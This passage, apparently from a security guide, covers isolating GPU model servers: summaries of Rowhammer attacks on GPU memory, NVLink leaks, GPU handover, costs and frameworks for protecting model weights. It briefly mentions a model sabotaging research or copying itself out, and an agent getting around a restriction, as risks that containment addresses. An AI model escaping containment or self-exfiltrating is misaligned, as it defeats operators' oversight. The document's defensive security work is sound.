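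The program could also make the GPU read and write the computer's main memory. The researchers had turned on the IOMMU, which confined the GPU to buffers that the driver shares with it. This didn't stop the attack, because the driver is designed on the assumption that only privileged parts of the GPU write to those buffers, and it uses one value from them as a length without checking it. A false length makes the driver overwrite its own data in the host's kernel, which the researchers used to gain root access. They assumed that an attacker could learn some kernel addresses through other known side channels.

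The driver weakness was present in every version the researchers tested from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, the last of which belongs to the R580 series that vLLM's CUDA 13 images normally need. The exploit also worked on an L4 server GPU and a laptop RTX 3080, although the researchers had to simulate the bit flips on those two. They recommend that NVIDIA make the driver check everything it reads from the GPU, which would block this route even if bits still flipped.

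Two other teams published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in 2026. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, both need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings. An operator who has never checked the setting may be vulnerable to simpler attacks than GPUBreach.

An exclusive GPU doesn't prevent any of this. Suppose Kubernetes has reserved one GPU for vLLM and the other team's containers use different ones. An intruder who gains control of vLLM, for example through the image-decoder flaw, can run any program on vLLM's GPU. If that GPU has weak memory cells, the intruder can go from its page tables to the host's driver, and then to every container on the machine. gVisor probably wouldn't help, because nvproxy doesn't check which memory the GPU reads or writes. The attack requires specially written GPU code, so someone who can only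 send prompts couldn't carry it out.

### Rowhammer with error correction turned on

NVIDIA's main advice after GPUHammer was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). On these cards, ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the GPU repair one wrong bit and detect two. It takes up about 6% of the memory, or 3 GB on an A6000, and GPUHammer measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning programs. ECC stopped the early attacks because bit flips were so rare that two almost never fell within the same 16 bytes.

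*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made bit flips common. Earlier attacks had opened the important rows no more often than the decoys, or only about twice as often. Just repeating the requests for the important rows doesn't work on a GPU, because the hardware merges them into one, so GPUThor spreads them across separate groups of threads. The team also found that the memory's defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh commands, which leaves long gaps. Together, these changes gave each important row 6.6 times as many activations as in GPUHammer.

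The team attacked four banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off:

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB | Pairs of flips within 16 bytes | Time for the whole exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 73,000 | 13 | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,000 | 15 | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 378,000 | 306 | 0.6 minutes |
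| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,000 | 53 | 1.1 minutes |

The last column includes finding a usable weak cell. With GPUHammer's method, the same exploit took almost 22 hours on the A6000.

ECC can detect the paired bit flips but not correct them. The A5000 also had two places where three bits flipped within 16 bytes. ECC can misidentify a triple flip as a single flip and change the wrong bit, and the program then continues with bad data.

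The researchers then turned on ECC on the A6000. Their attack caused 94 double errors and one triple error across four banks, and they found two ways to become root on the host:

- **With the triple error**, the GPU carried on normally, so they could use the GPUBreach method. This worked even with the IOMMU on.
- **With a double error**, the driver stops all programs on the GPU, but only after about 10 milliseconds. That was long enough to take over the host if the IOMMU was off. Of the 94 double errors, 26 were in suitable positions.

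In both cases, the attacker first has to find the right cells without setting off the error. Finding them took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstates this result by saying that the attack reaches root with ECC on for all four cards. The paper shows this only for the A6000, because the team rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack because it had more multiple flips, but nobody has demonstrated this.

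In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls the attack "partially effective". That is fair for a card with both ECC and the IOMMU on, where success depended on a single triple error in four banks, but it understates the risk to a card with ECC off, which an attacker can take over in about a minute. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers offered A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

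ECC is therefore still worth enabling on these cards despite its overhead. It lengthens an attack from a minute to several days, and the attack leaves traces because the GPU counts the errors it corrects. The operator should also turn on the IOMMU and set an alert for sudden rises in the error count. The alert isn't completely reliable, since the counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors.

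### HBM, GDDR7 and newer cards

The example company's eight data-centre GPUs probably use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips on top of one another. Nobody in this line of research has produced a bit flip on a GPU with HBM. GPUHammer failed on an A100 with HBM2e, and GPUThor failed on an A30 with HBM2. GPUThor also produced no flips on the A10, L4, L40 or RTX 4090, or on several workstation cards from the generation after the A6000.

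Despite these results, the GPUs may be vulnerable. GPUThor tested only 1 GB of memory on each, using patterns designed for the A6000 and related GPUs. Separate laboratory tests of HBM2 chips outside a GPU have produced bit flips after about 20,000 activations. The A100's memory also has error correction inside the chips, which may have hidden single bit flips.

No test covers HBM3, the memory in the H100, or GDDR7, the memory in some recent workstation and gaming cards. Both have error correction inside the chips. Lin and colleagues expect it to make attacks harder but not impossible, because researchers have bypassed similar protection in DDR5, an ordinary type of computer memory. In a 2025 security notice, NVIDIA indicated that Rowhammer may affect four generations of its GPUs, up to Blackwell. No attack on the H100 has been published so far, but it would be unwise for a company to rely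 on that for the life of the machine, given that GPUThor found thousands of times more bit flips on the A6000 than GPUHammer had a year earlier.

### How far passthrough confines the damage

A virtual machine doesn't prevent the flips. GPUThor tested the three rented cards from inside virtual machines, and the A5000 produced more flips than any other card.

GPUBreach got into the host through the GPU driver in the host's kernel. With passthrough, that driver runs in the tenant's virtual machine, so the same attack should give the attacker root only in that virtual machine.

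The attack may even be easier inside the virtual machine. The IOMMU normally lets a passed-through GPU reach all of the virtual machine's memory, because the host has no information about which parts the tenant's driver would protect. An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables could write directly to the tenant's kernel, as GDDRHammer and GeForge do on a host with no IOMMU. GPUThor's double errors should also be enough for this. If the virtual machine runs all of one team's containers, the attacker would gain control of all of them. Kata Containers should limit the damage to the pod.

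To go further, the attacker would need a flaw in the hypervisor or a mistake in the IOMMU's settings. The three papers show no escape from a virtual machine, but they also report no serious attempt at one. Lin and colleagues focused on GPUs attached directly to the host and listed confidential computing as unknown. The case for passthrough therefore rests on its design, which has had little testing so far. The case is still strong because passthrough denies the attacker the specific weakness that led to the host.

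Attackers can also use Rowhammer to cause an outage. On the four cards that GPUThor broke, an uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU, which stays unusable until someone resets it. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered 23.5 such errors per day of hammering. An earlier study put the average recovery time for a cloud machine at 0.3 hours, so every 24 hours of hammering would cause about 7 hours of repairs, and the machine would be out of service 23% of the time. If the operator has to restart the whole machine, tenants using its other GPUs also lose service, even with passthrough. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can often limit such an error to the program that caused it.

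### Leaks between separate GPUs

Two tenants with separate GPUs may still share NVLink connections. When one program sends a lot of data over a link, another program's transfers take slightly longer. *Beyond the Bridge* (2025) reports that an attacker without special permissions can use these delays to learn about a victim's activity. Two cooperating programs on different GPUs could also use the delays to exchange 33 kilobits per second, about as fast as the TLB channel between MIG partitions on the A100.

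NVBleed, another NVLink attack from 2025, crossed a stronger boundary by leaking information between virtual machines that had separate GPUs. The test used a Google Cloud server with V100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017. Passing a GPU through to a virtual machine there didn't isolate its NVLink traffic from other tenants.

It's unclear whether this still works on current machines. The switches in newer eight-GPU servers can stop data from passing between groups of GPUs, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether heavy traffic in one group delays another. Blackwell's encryption wouldn't rule out the leak, because it hides the content of the traffic but not its timing or volume. Tenants with one GPU each can avoid the problem if the operator turns off NVLink for them, since a model on a single GPU doesn't use it. A tenant who needs several GPUs and is worried about this leak should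 take the whole machine.

### Handing a GPU to the next tenant

When an operator gives a GPU to a new tenant, the previous tenant's data can remain in several kinds of memory, as LeftoverLocals showed on GPUs from manufacturers other than NVIDIA. NVIDIA's software appears to clear memory between programs. In the GPUBreach experiments, the pages a victim program had used contained only zeros afterwards, so the attackers had to read the victim's key during the roughly 0.6 milliseconds it was in memory. An operator shouldn't rely on this alone when the tenants are strangers. Overwriting the whole memory and then resetting the GPU takes minutes at most.

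Resetting a GPU doesn't undo all the damage a hostile tenant can do. When an A6000 detects an uncorrectable error, it permanently replaces the affected memory row at the next reset with one of the bank's eight spares. GPUThor used up all eight spares in one bank within 18 hours, after which the card reported itself as faulty and qualified for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy. After that, errors in that bank could recur in the same places even after a restart. A hostile tenant could therefore hand back a GPU that is easier for the next attacker to exploit.

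Tenants can also turn off ECC inside their virtual machines on Amazon's and Google's clouds, as Lin and colleagues point out, and the setting can survive a restart. The record of faulty rows can be erased too. The GPUThor team did this repeatedly on its own card, using a public tool to rewrite the small store that holds the record. The team had full control of the machine, and the paper doesn't test whether a tenant could do the same through passthrough, but the operator should assume that it might be possible.

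A careful handover would go in this order:

1. Shut down the old tenant's containers or virtual machine and delete its disks.
2. Save the GPU's error counts and its list of replaced rows, and compare them with the values from before the tenancy.
3. Overwrite the GPU's memory and reset the GPU.
4. Compare the firmware version and settings with a known good state, and turn ECC back on.
5. Withdraw the GPU from service if it has an unexplained jump in errors or no spare rows left in a bank.

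The version number in step 4 is weak evidence because altered firmware could report a false one. GPUs with a confidential mode can produce the signed report used for attestation, which is much harder to forge. If the tenant had the whole machine, the operator also has to check the firmware of the motherboard, disks and network cards, and should reinstall the operating system.

### What a dedicated GPU costs

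An idle GPU costs as much as a busy one, so the hourly price is a poor way to compare these arrangements. It is better to divide the price by the utilisation, meaning the share of the paid time in which the GPU does work that somebody needs:

Cost per useful GPU-hour = price per GPU-hour ÷ utilisation

The prices and utilisations in this table are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Price per GPU-hour | Utilisation | Cost per useful GPU-hour |
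|---|---|---|---|
| Large GPU shared by several workloads | $3 | 75% | $4 |
| Large GPU dedicated to a busy model server | $3 | 60% | $5 |
| Large GPU dedicated to a lightly used model | $3 | 30% | $10 |
| Eight-GPU machine for a tenant that needs two GPUs, each busy 60% of the time | $3 | 15% | $20 |
| Small GPU dedicated to a small model | $1 | 50% | $2 |

In the last case for the eight-GPU machine, the tenant pays for eight GPUs and does 1.2 GPUs' worth of work, a utilisation of 15%.

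For a busy model server, dedicating the GPU adds only $1 per useful hour, or 25%. The decision is harder for the lightly used model, whose GPU costs $2,190 over a 730-hour month and does 219 hours of useful work. The same work on the shared GPU would cost $876, so the company would pay $1,314 a month for the extra isolation. That may be worth paying for a server that handles medical records, but not for an internal test.

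Security measures that slow the GPU down also raise the cost if the company has to pay for more GPU time to make up the difference. For example, if ECC slowed the busy server by 10%, the same work would cost $5.56 instead of $5. If the server could use its idle time instead, there would be no extra cost.

The small GPU is the cheapest choice in the table, even though it isn't shared. A company with several small models could give each team its own inexpensive card instead of partitioning a large one. But many inexpensive cards use GDDR6 memory, and the four cards that GPUThor broke all use it. A company that buys such cards should turn on ECC and the IOMMU, and pass each card through to its team's own virtual machine.

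## Choosing the level of isolation by risk

Stronger isolation usually costs money or flexibility, so a company should pay for it only where it blocks an attack worth worrying about. Four questions help it decide:

1. Who supplies the code, the image or the model?
2. Who can send requests?
3. What would the company lose if an attacker took over the host?
4. Who shares the kernel, the GPU and the network?

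The answers about code and requests show how easily an attacker could run a program on the machine, and those about losses and sharing show what that program could reach.

### What each answer calls for

A customer who uploads a container image doesn't have to break in to run code on the server. They can run any program in the container for weeks while waiting for another kernel flaw like Copy Fail to become public. Code from outside therefore needs its own kernel or a sandbox. The gVisor sandbox is usually enough for code that doesn't use a GPU, but GPU code needs a virtual machine because gVisor forwards GPU commands to the driver in the host's kernel.

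A model can count as code too. Alibaba Cloud recommends a sandbox with its own kernel for untrusted third-party models, which makes sense for a model that uses pickle or needs `--trust-remote-code`. A safetensors file from a known developer is much closer to data, so a container is enough.

People who can only send requests have to find a flaw in the server before they can break in. Employees with company accounts are few, and the company can trace what they send. If the server is open to the public, the operator should assume that somebody will get in eventually, given how many flaws researchers found in vLLM in 2026 alone. That doesn't justify a virtual machine by itself, but it makes what an intruder could reach from the container more important.

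The risk also depends on the kind of request the server accepts. PEACH, Wiz's framework for keeping the customers of a cloud service apart, starts by rating the complexity of each customer-facing interface, because complex interfaces are more likely to have vulnerabilities. Wiz's *Modeling Tenant Isolation* rates a data entry form as simple and a database client as complex. A vLLM server that decodes strangers' images is closer in complexity to the database client. The company can simplify the interface by having the reverse proxy reject everything except text, though text prompts alone have crashed vLLM.

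To estimate its losses, the company has to list what the host holds outside the container. A stronger boundary around the vLLM container protects the other containers and the host's own credentials, but not the prompts, the weights and any access tokens stored inside, because an intruder in the container already has them.

Removing a credential can take less work than building a stronger boundary around it. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes how researchers broke out of a restricted query engine in Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database, and reached a system that handled many customers' queries. The databases were elsewhere, but credentials on that system led to a key that could open any customer's database. Microsoft blocked the attack within two days of the report in November 2025 and found no sign that anyone else had used it, but did not finish rolling out a new design without the key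 until July 2026.

The company should consider kernel, GPU and network isolation separately, because a workload can have its own GPU and still share a kernel. One team's containers can share all three. Tenants who don't trust each other need separate kernels, and also separate GPUs unless they can accept leaking information such as which model is running. If a tenant uses several GPUs, the links between them may also be shared with other tenants.

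This table combines the answers about code, requests and sharing:

| How an attacker could start | Only one team uses the machine | Another team in the company uses it too | Strangers use it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked code, requests from staff | Container | Container | Virtual machine |
| Checked code, requests from the public | Container | Virtual machine | Virtual machine with its own GPUs |
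| Code from outside | Virtual machine, or gVisor without a GPU | Virtual machine, or gVisor without a GPU | Virtual machine with its own GPUs |

The table assumes that the company could recover from losing what is on the host. If it couldn't, as with medical records or a secret model, the workload should have a machine to itself, even where the table allows a container. If a foreign government might try to steal the data, the machine also needs an isolated network.

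### What the published schemes require

Governments, companies and research groups have published guidance on parts of this decision. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies, is for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. It recommends running models in "hardened containers or virtual machines" but gives no rule for choosing between them. It is stricter about model weights, recommending that they be kept in a separate enclave or a hardware security module (a device built to protect secrets) and that access require two people. It advises operators to install the GPU manufacturer's patches but doesn't discuss sharing GPUs.

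RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Time allowed to update production systems | Where the weights are | Suggested limit on output |
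|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Up to a month | Mostly ordinary cloud servers | None |
| SL2 | 21 days | Servers only, never laptops | None |
| SL3 | 7 days for critical updates | Machines not shared with less secure uses or other organisations | 1% of the weights' size per year, for staff who run their own code on them |
| SL4 | As SL3 | Separate servers with no other use, and confidential computing when available | 5% of the weights' size per year, for all connections together |
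| SL5 | As SL3 | A completely isolated network, or special tamperproof hardware | 50 GB a month from the isolated network |

The seven-day deadline already looks slow. CISA's 2026 method allows three days for a flaw like the one in vLLM's image decoder.

RAND barely covers containers or virtual machines, probably because it focuses on theft of the weights, which an intruder in the model server's container can already read. It does require independent layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), each of which should hold even if all the others fail. A container inside a virtual machine would count as two layers only if the container could hold on its own, which is hard to argue after Copy Fail. RAND also has no rules for dividing a GPU, but it bans shared machines from SL3 upwards, which rules out sharing a GPU with another organisation.

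*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top security level, SL5, into a draft standard. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights must stay in enclaves that run only tested and signed code, inside a network with no outside connections. The enclaves' GPUs must encrypt traffic between one another and be able to deny the host access to their memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs don't fully meet this requirement, because their memory isolation depends on the processor's confidential mode. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

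PEACH is the most useful scheme for choosing between containers and virtual machines. Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation* describes a well-hardened virtual machine as suitable for any interface, but a container as usually adequate only for a simple one. A PEACH review then covers five things that can undermine either boundary: privileges, encryption, authentication, network connections and leftovers such as stored secrets. PEACH doesn't cover GPUs, so a company has to add its own questions about drivers, memory and the links between cards.

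The cloud providers' advice is more practical but leaves similar gaps. Google Cloud tells companies that serve a model to several tenants to consider dedicated node pools (groups of machines reserved for particular work), network policies, per-tenant request limits and a separate encryption key for each tenant's stored data. Alibaba Cloud recommends the Restricted pod standard for ordinary workloads. Neither guide explains when tenants may share a GPU.

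| Scheme | Containers and virtual machines | GPUs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies | Either, if hardened | Install the manufacturer's patches | How to choose a boundary |
| RAND | Almost nothing | No shared machines from SL3, confidential computing from SL4 | Separation between containers |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Only signed code in the enclaves | Encrypted links, and memory that the host can't read | Models that serve the public |
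| Wiz | Virtual machines for any interface, containers for simple ones | Nothing | GPUs |
| Google Cloud | Dedicated nodes for tenants, gVisor or Kata for untrusted code | Confidential nodes for sensitive work | Sharing a GPU |
| Alibaba Cloud | Restricted pods, and virtual-machine sandboxes for untrusted models | Watch for cryptocurrency mining | Sharing a GPU |

NIST may eventually fill some of these gaps. Its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, leaves some details for each organisation to decide. For example, one control requires an organisation to divide its system into separate domains, but lets it choose physical or logical separation. An overlay specifies these details for one kind of system, as the SL5 draft does for secret weights. NIST published a concept paper for a set of AI overlays in August 2025. NIST (2026), the annotated outline that followed in January, covers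 predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, so it has limited use for someone running a language model.

A newer US document addresses a different danger, that the model itself does something its operator didn't authorise. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident. The practices cover incident management but don't set out how to choose an isolation boundary.

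### The dispute over containers

Many security researchers don't count a container as a boundary between customers who don't trust each other. After CosmosEscape, Wiz argued that the boundary around whatever a tenant can run should have a small, heavily audited attack surface. The Linux kernel doesn't fit that description, as the vulnerabilities Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia showed in 2026. Virtual machines have flaws too, such as PwnEscape in the same year, but they expose much less code to an attacker.

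Some cloud services are built on the same assumption. Azure Container Instances is a Microsoft service that runs customers' containers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that on Kubernetes the service used the node's virtual machine as the boundary between customers.

Operators who run a single trusted workload have a reasonable case against adding a virtual machine. If vLLM is the only program of any value on a machine, an intruder in its container has already reached the prompts and the weights, and gains little more by escaping to the host. The virtual machine would also add a second kernel to patch, and with Kata, the node could no longer run ordinary GPU containers. In a public cloud, the node is usually a virtual machine already, so the provider has separated it from other customers. PEACH partly supports this argument, warning against "over-isolation"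 and advising vendors to use no more separation than they need.

A container is enough isolation only if the host holds nothing else of value to an attacker. A Kubernetes node has its own credentials for the cluster, and an attacker with root on the node can read the secrets of every pod running on it. The attacker can also turn off monitoring software that runs on the host. An operator who relies on a container should therefore limit what the node's credentials can do and send logs to another machine.

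A virtual machine can also give false confidence. Researchers exploited ChaosDB, an earlier flaw in Cosmos DB, starting from a notebook where customers could run code. According to Wiz, each notebook ran in a container inside a virtual machine, but a management server accepted certificates that the researchers had signed themselves and returned other customers' encrypted keys. The researchers then obtained an administrator's certificate that could decrypt those keys.

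The researchers are right about strangers' code, and the operators are mostly right about a machine with one job. The choice is harder when two teams in one company share a machine, because either team may let an attacker in even though they don't attack each other. The best first step is then often to move the most exposed program to another machine.

### Four cases

The first case is an internal chatbot that lets one company's employees use a vetted open-weight model on a machine that runs only one team's software. The partner agencies advise inspecting an imported model in a separate development zone before it enters the company's main systems. After that, a hardened container is enough, and the team's own programs can share a GPU by time-slicing or MPS. The most likely losses come from a stolen employee account or a malicious package, and either could expose prompts even if the model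 ran in a virtual machine. If the team later lets the chatbot run code that the model writes, it should run that code in gVisor or Kata and can leave vLLM in the hardened container.

The running example is harder because vLLM and the other team's web application are both exposed to the internet. The web application doesn't need a GPU, so the company should move it to an ordinary virtual machine on another host. This is cheap and removes the easiest route from the other team's software to the model server. The data-processing job still shares a kernel with vLLM, and an intruder in vLLM could attack the job through that kernel. If the model fits on four GPUs, the company should create one virtual machine for each team and pass four GPUs through to each.

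Each virtual machine then becomes a Kubernetes node. The company has to restrict each team's pods to that team's node, or Kubernetes may put both teams' containers on the same kernel. If the model needs all eight GPUs, as Kimi K3 does in AMD's recipe, the data-processing job has to move to another machine too. vLLM then runs alone on the machine, so a hardened container is enough.

A service that runs customers' containers can't choose its customers' images. It can scan them and warn customers about old packages, but it can't rely on the results, since scanners don't detect new malware. It should concentrate its own scanning on the host, the hypervisor and the system inside each virtual machine. Every customer needs a separate virtual machine, with NVIDIA's container tools inside it so that a flaw like NVIDIAScape doesn't reach the host. Each customer should also have whole GPUs, which the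 operator checks and clears before giving them to the next customer. No machine that runs customers' code should hold a key that works for more than one customer.

A developer's unreleased frontier weights are the most valuable target of the four, so the developer should aim for at least SL4 and plan for SL5. The weights need their own machines, so isolation between tenants matters less than limits on who can enter, what code can run and how much data can leave. vLLM would be a problem here, because RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review due to their many dependencies. The developer would have to put great effort into securing one or write a smaller server.

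RAND's suggested output limit shows how restrictive SL4 would be. Suppose the weights take up 1 TB, with 16 bits for each weight. Five per cent of that is 50 GB a year:

50 GB ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,600 bytes per second

At about four bytes of text per token, this allows roughly 400 tokens a second. RAND also advises assuming that a thief would copy only 4 bits of each weight, which reduces the limit to about 100 tokens a second. By comparison, Asad and Grunseid's single B200 produced 1,772 tokens a second with a small model. A limit like this could suit a small group of researchers, but not a public service. RAND says the right figure needs more research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to stay within a limit, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers and placing systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave.

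| | Internal chatbot | Two teams, one machine | Customers' own containers | Unreleased frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image** | Maintained vLLM image, pinned by digest, no root | The same, updated weekly | Customer's choice, with a minimal operator-built system around it | Built internally from reviewed code, signed |
| **Scanning** | At build and daily | The same, plus hosts and drivers | Operator's own systems, with customers' images scanned only as a service to them | The same as for two teams, plus source review and build provenance |
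| **Network** | Requests from the company's login gateway only, no outbound connections | Requests from the reverse proxy only, no outbound connections | No traffic between customers, no metadata service | No internet, with output limited by hardware |
| **Kernel boundary** | Hardened container | One virtual machine per team | One virtual machine per customer | Separate machines, in confidential mode |
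| **GPUs** | Shared within the team | Four per team, by passthrough | Whole GPUs by passthrough, or a whole machine | Whole machines with encrypted links |
| **Remaining risk** | Stolen accounts and malicious packages | Flaws in vLLM that expose one customer's data to another | Hypervisor flaws, leaks over GPU links, damaged GPUs | Insiders, physical attacks, states and the model itself |

Confidential mode doesn't remove the physical risk to frontier weights, because GPU manufacturers exclude physical attacks from its threat model. The SL5 draft mentions models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, but doesn't yet include measures specific to them. Isolating the weights also doesn't protect the developer's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these are spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation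 can reveal some of them.

The risk rises again when the developer releases the model to customers. SecurityWeek quotes RAND's 2024 judgement that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible".

### When to move a workload up a level

The clearest reason to strengthen a workload's isolation is that someone outside the team can run code on the machine. A small change can allow this, such as adding `--trust-remote-code` to try a new model or giving a chatbot a tool that executes Python. The company should move the workload from a container to a sandbox or a virtual machine before making such a change.

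Other events should also prompt a move:

- **The server opens to the public.** If it shares a machine with another team, it needs a virtual machine.
- **The host receives something more valuable.** If the company fine-tunes its model on patient records, for example, the server should get its own machine.
- **A new tenant arrives.** A company that starts renting out spare GPUs has strangers on its hardware and needs a virtual machine for each of them.
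- **An exploit appears before the patch.** This happened to Ubuntu in September 2026. The company can move one team's work to another machine until the patch arrives.
- **Researchers flip bits in HBM3.** Containers with separate GPUs on one host would then need virtual machines, because an intruder might get from a GPU to the host's driver.
- **Someone breaks in, or an agent gets around a restriction.** The company should find out which boundary failed and strengthen it before restarting the workload.

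Wiz advises repeating the whole isolation review before every major release and testing the boundaries automatically in between. vLLM's settings can change much more often than major releases happen. Alibaba Cloud recommends Gatekeeper, an admission controller that rejects pods with forbidden settings, such as `privileged`. The example company could write a rule that rejects pods using `--trust-remote-code` on any node without a sandbox, so that an engineer who adds the option has to ask for a stronger boundary first.
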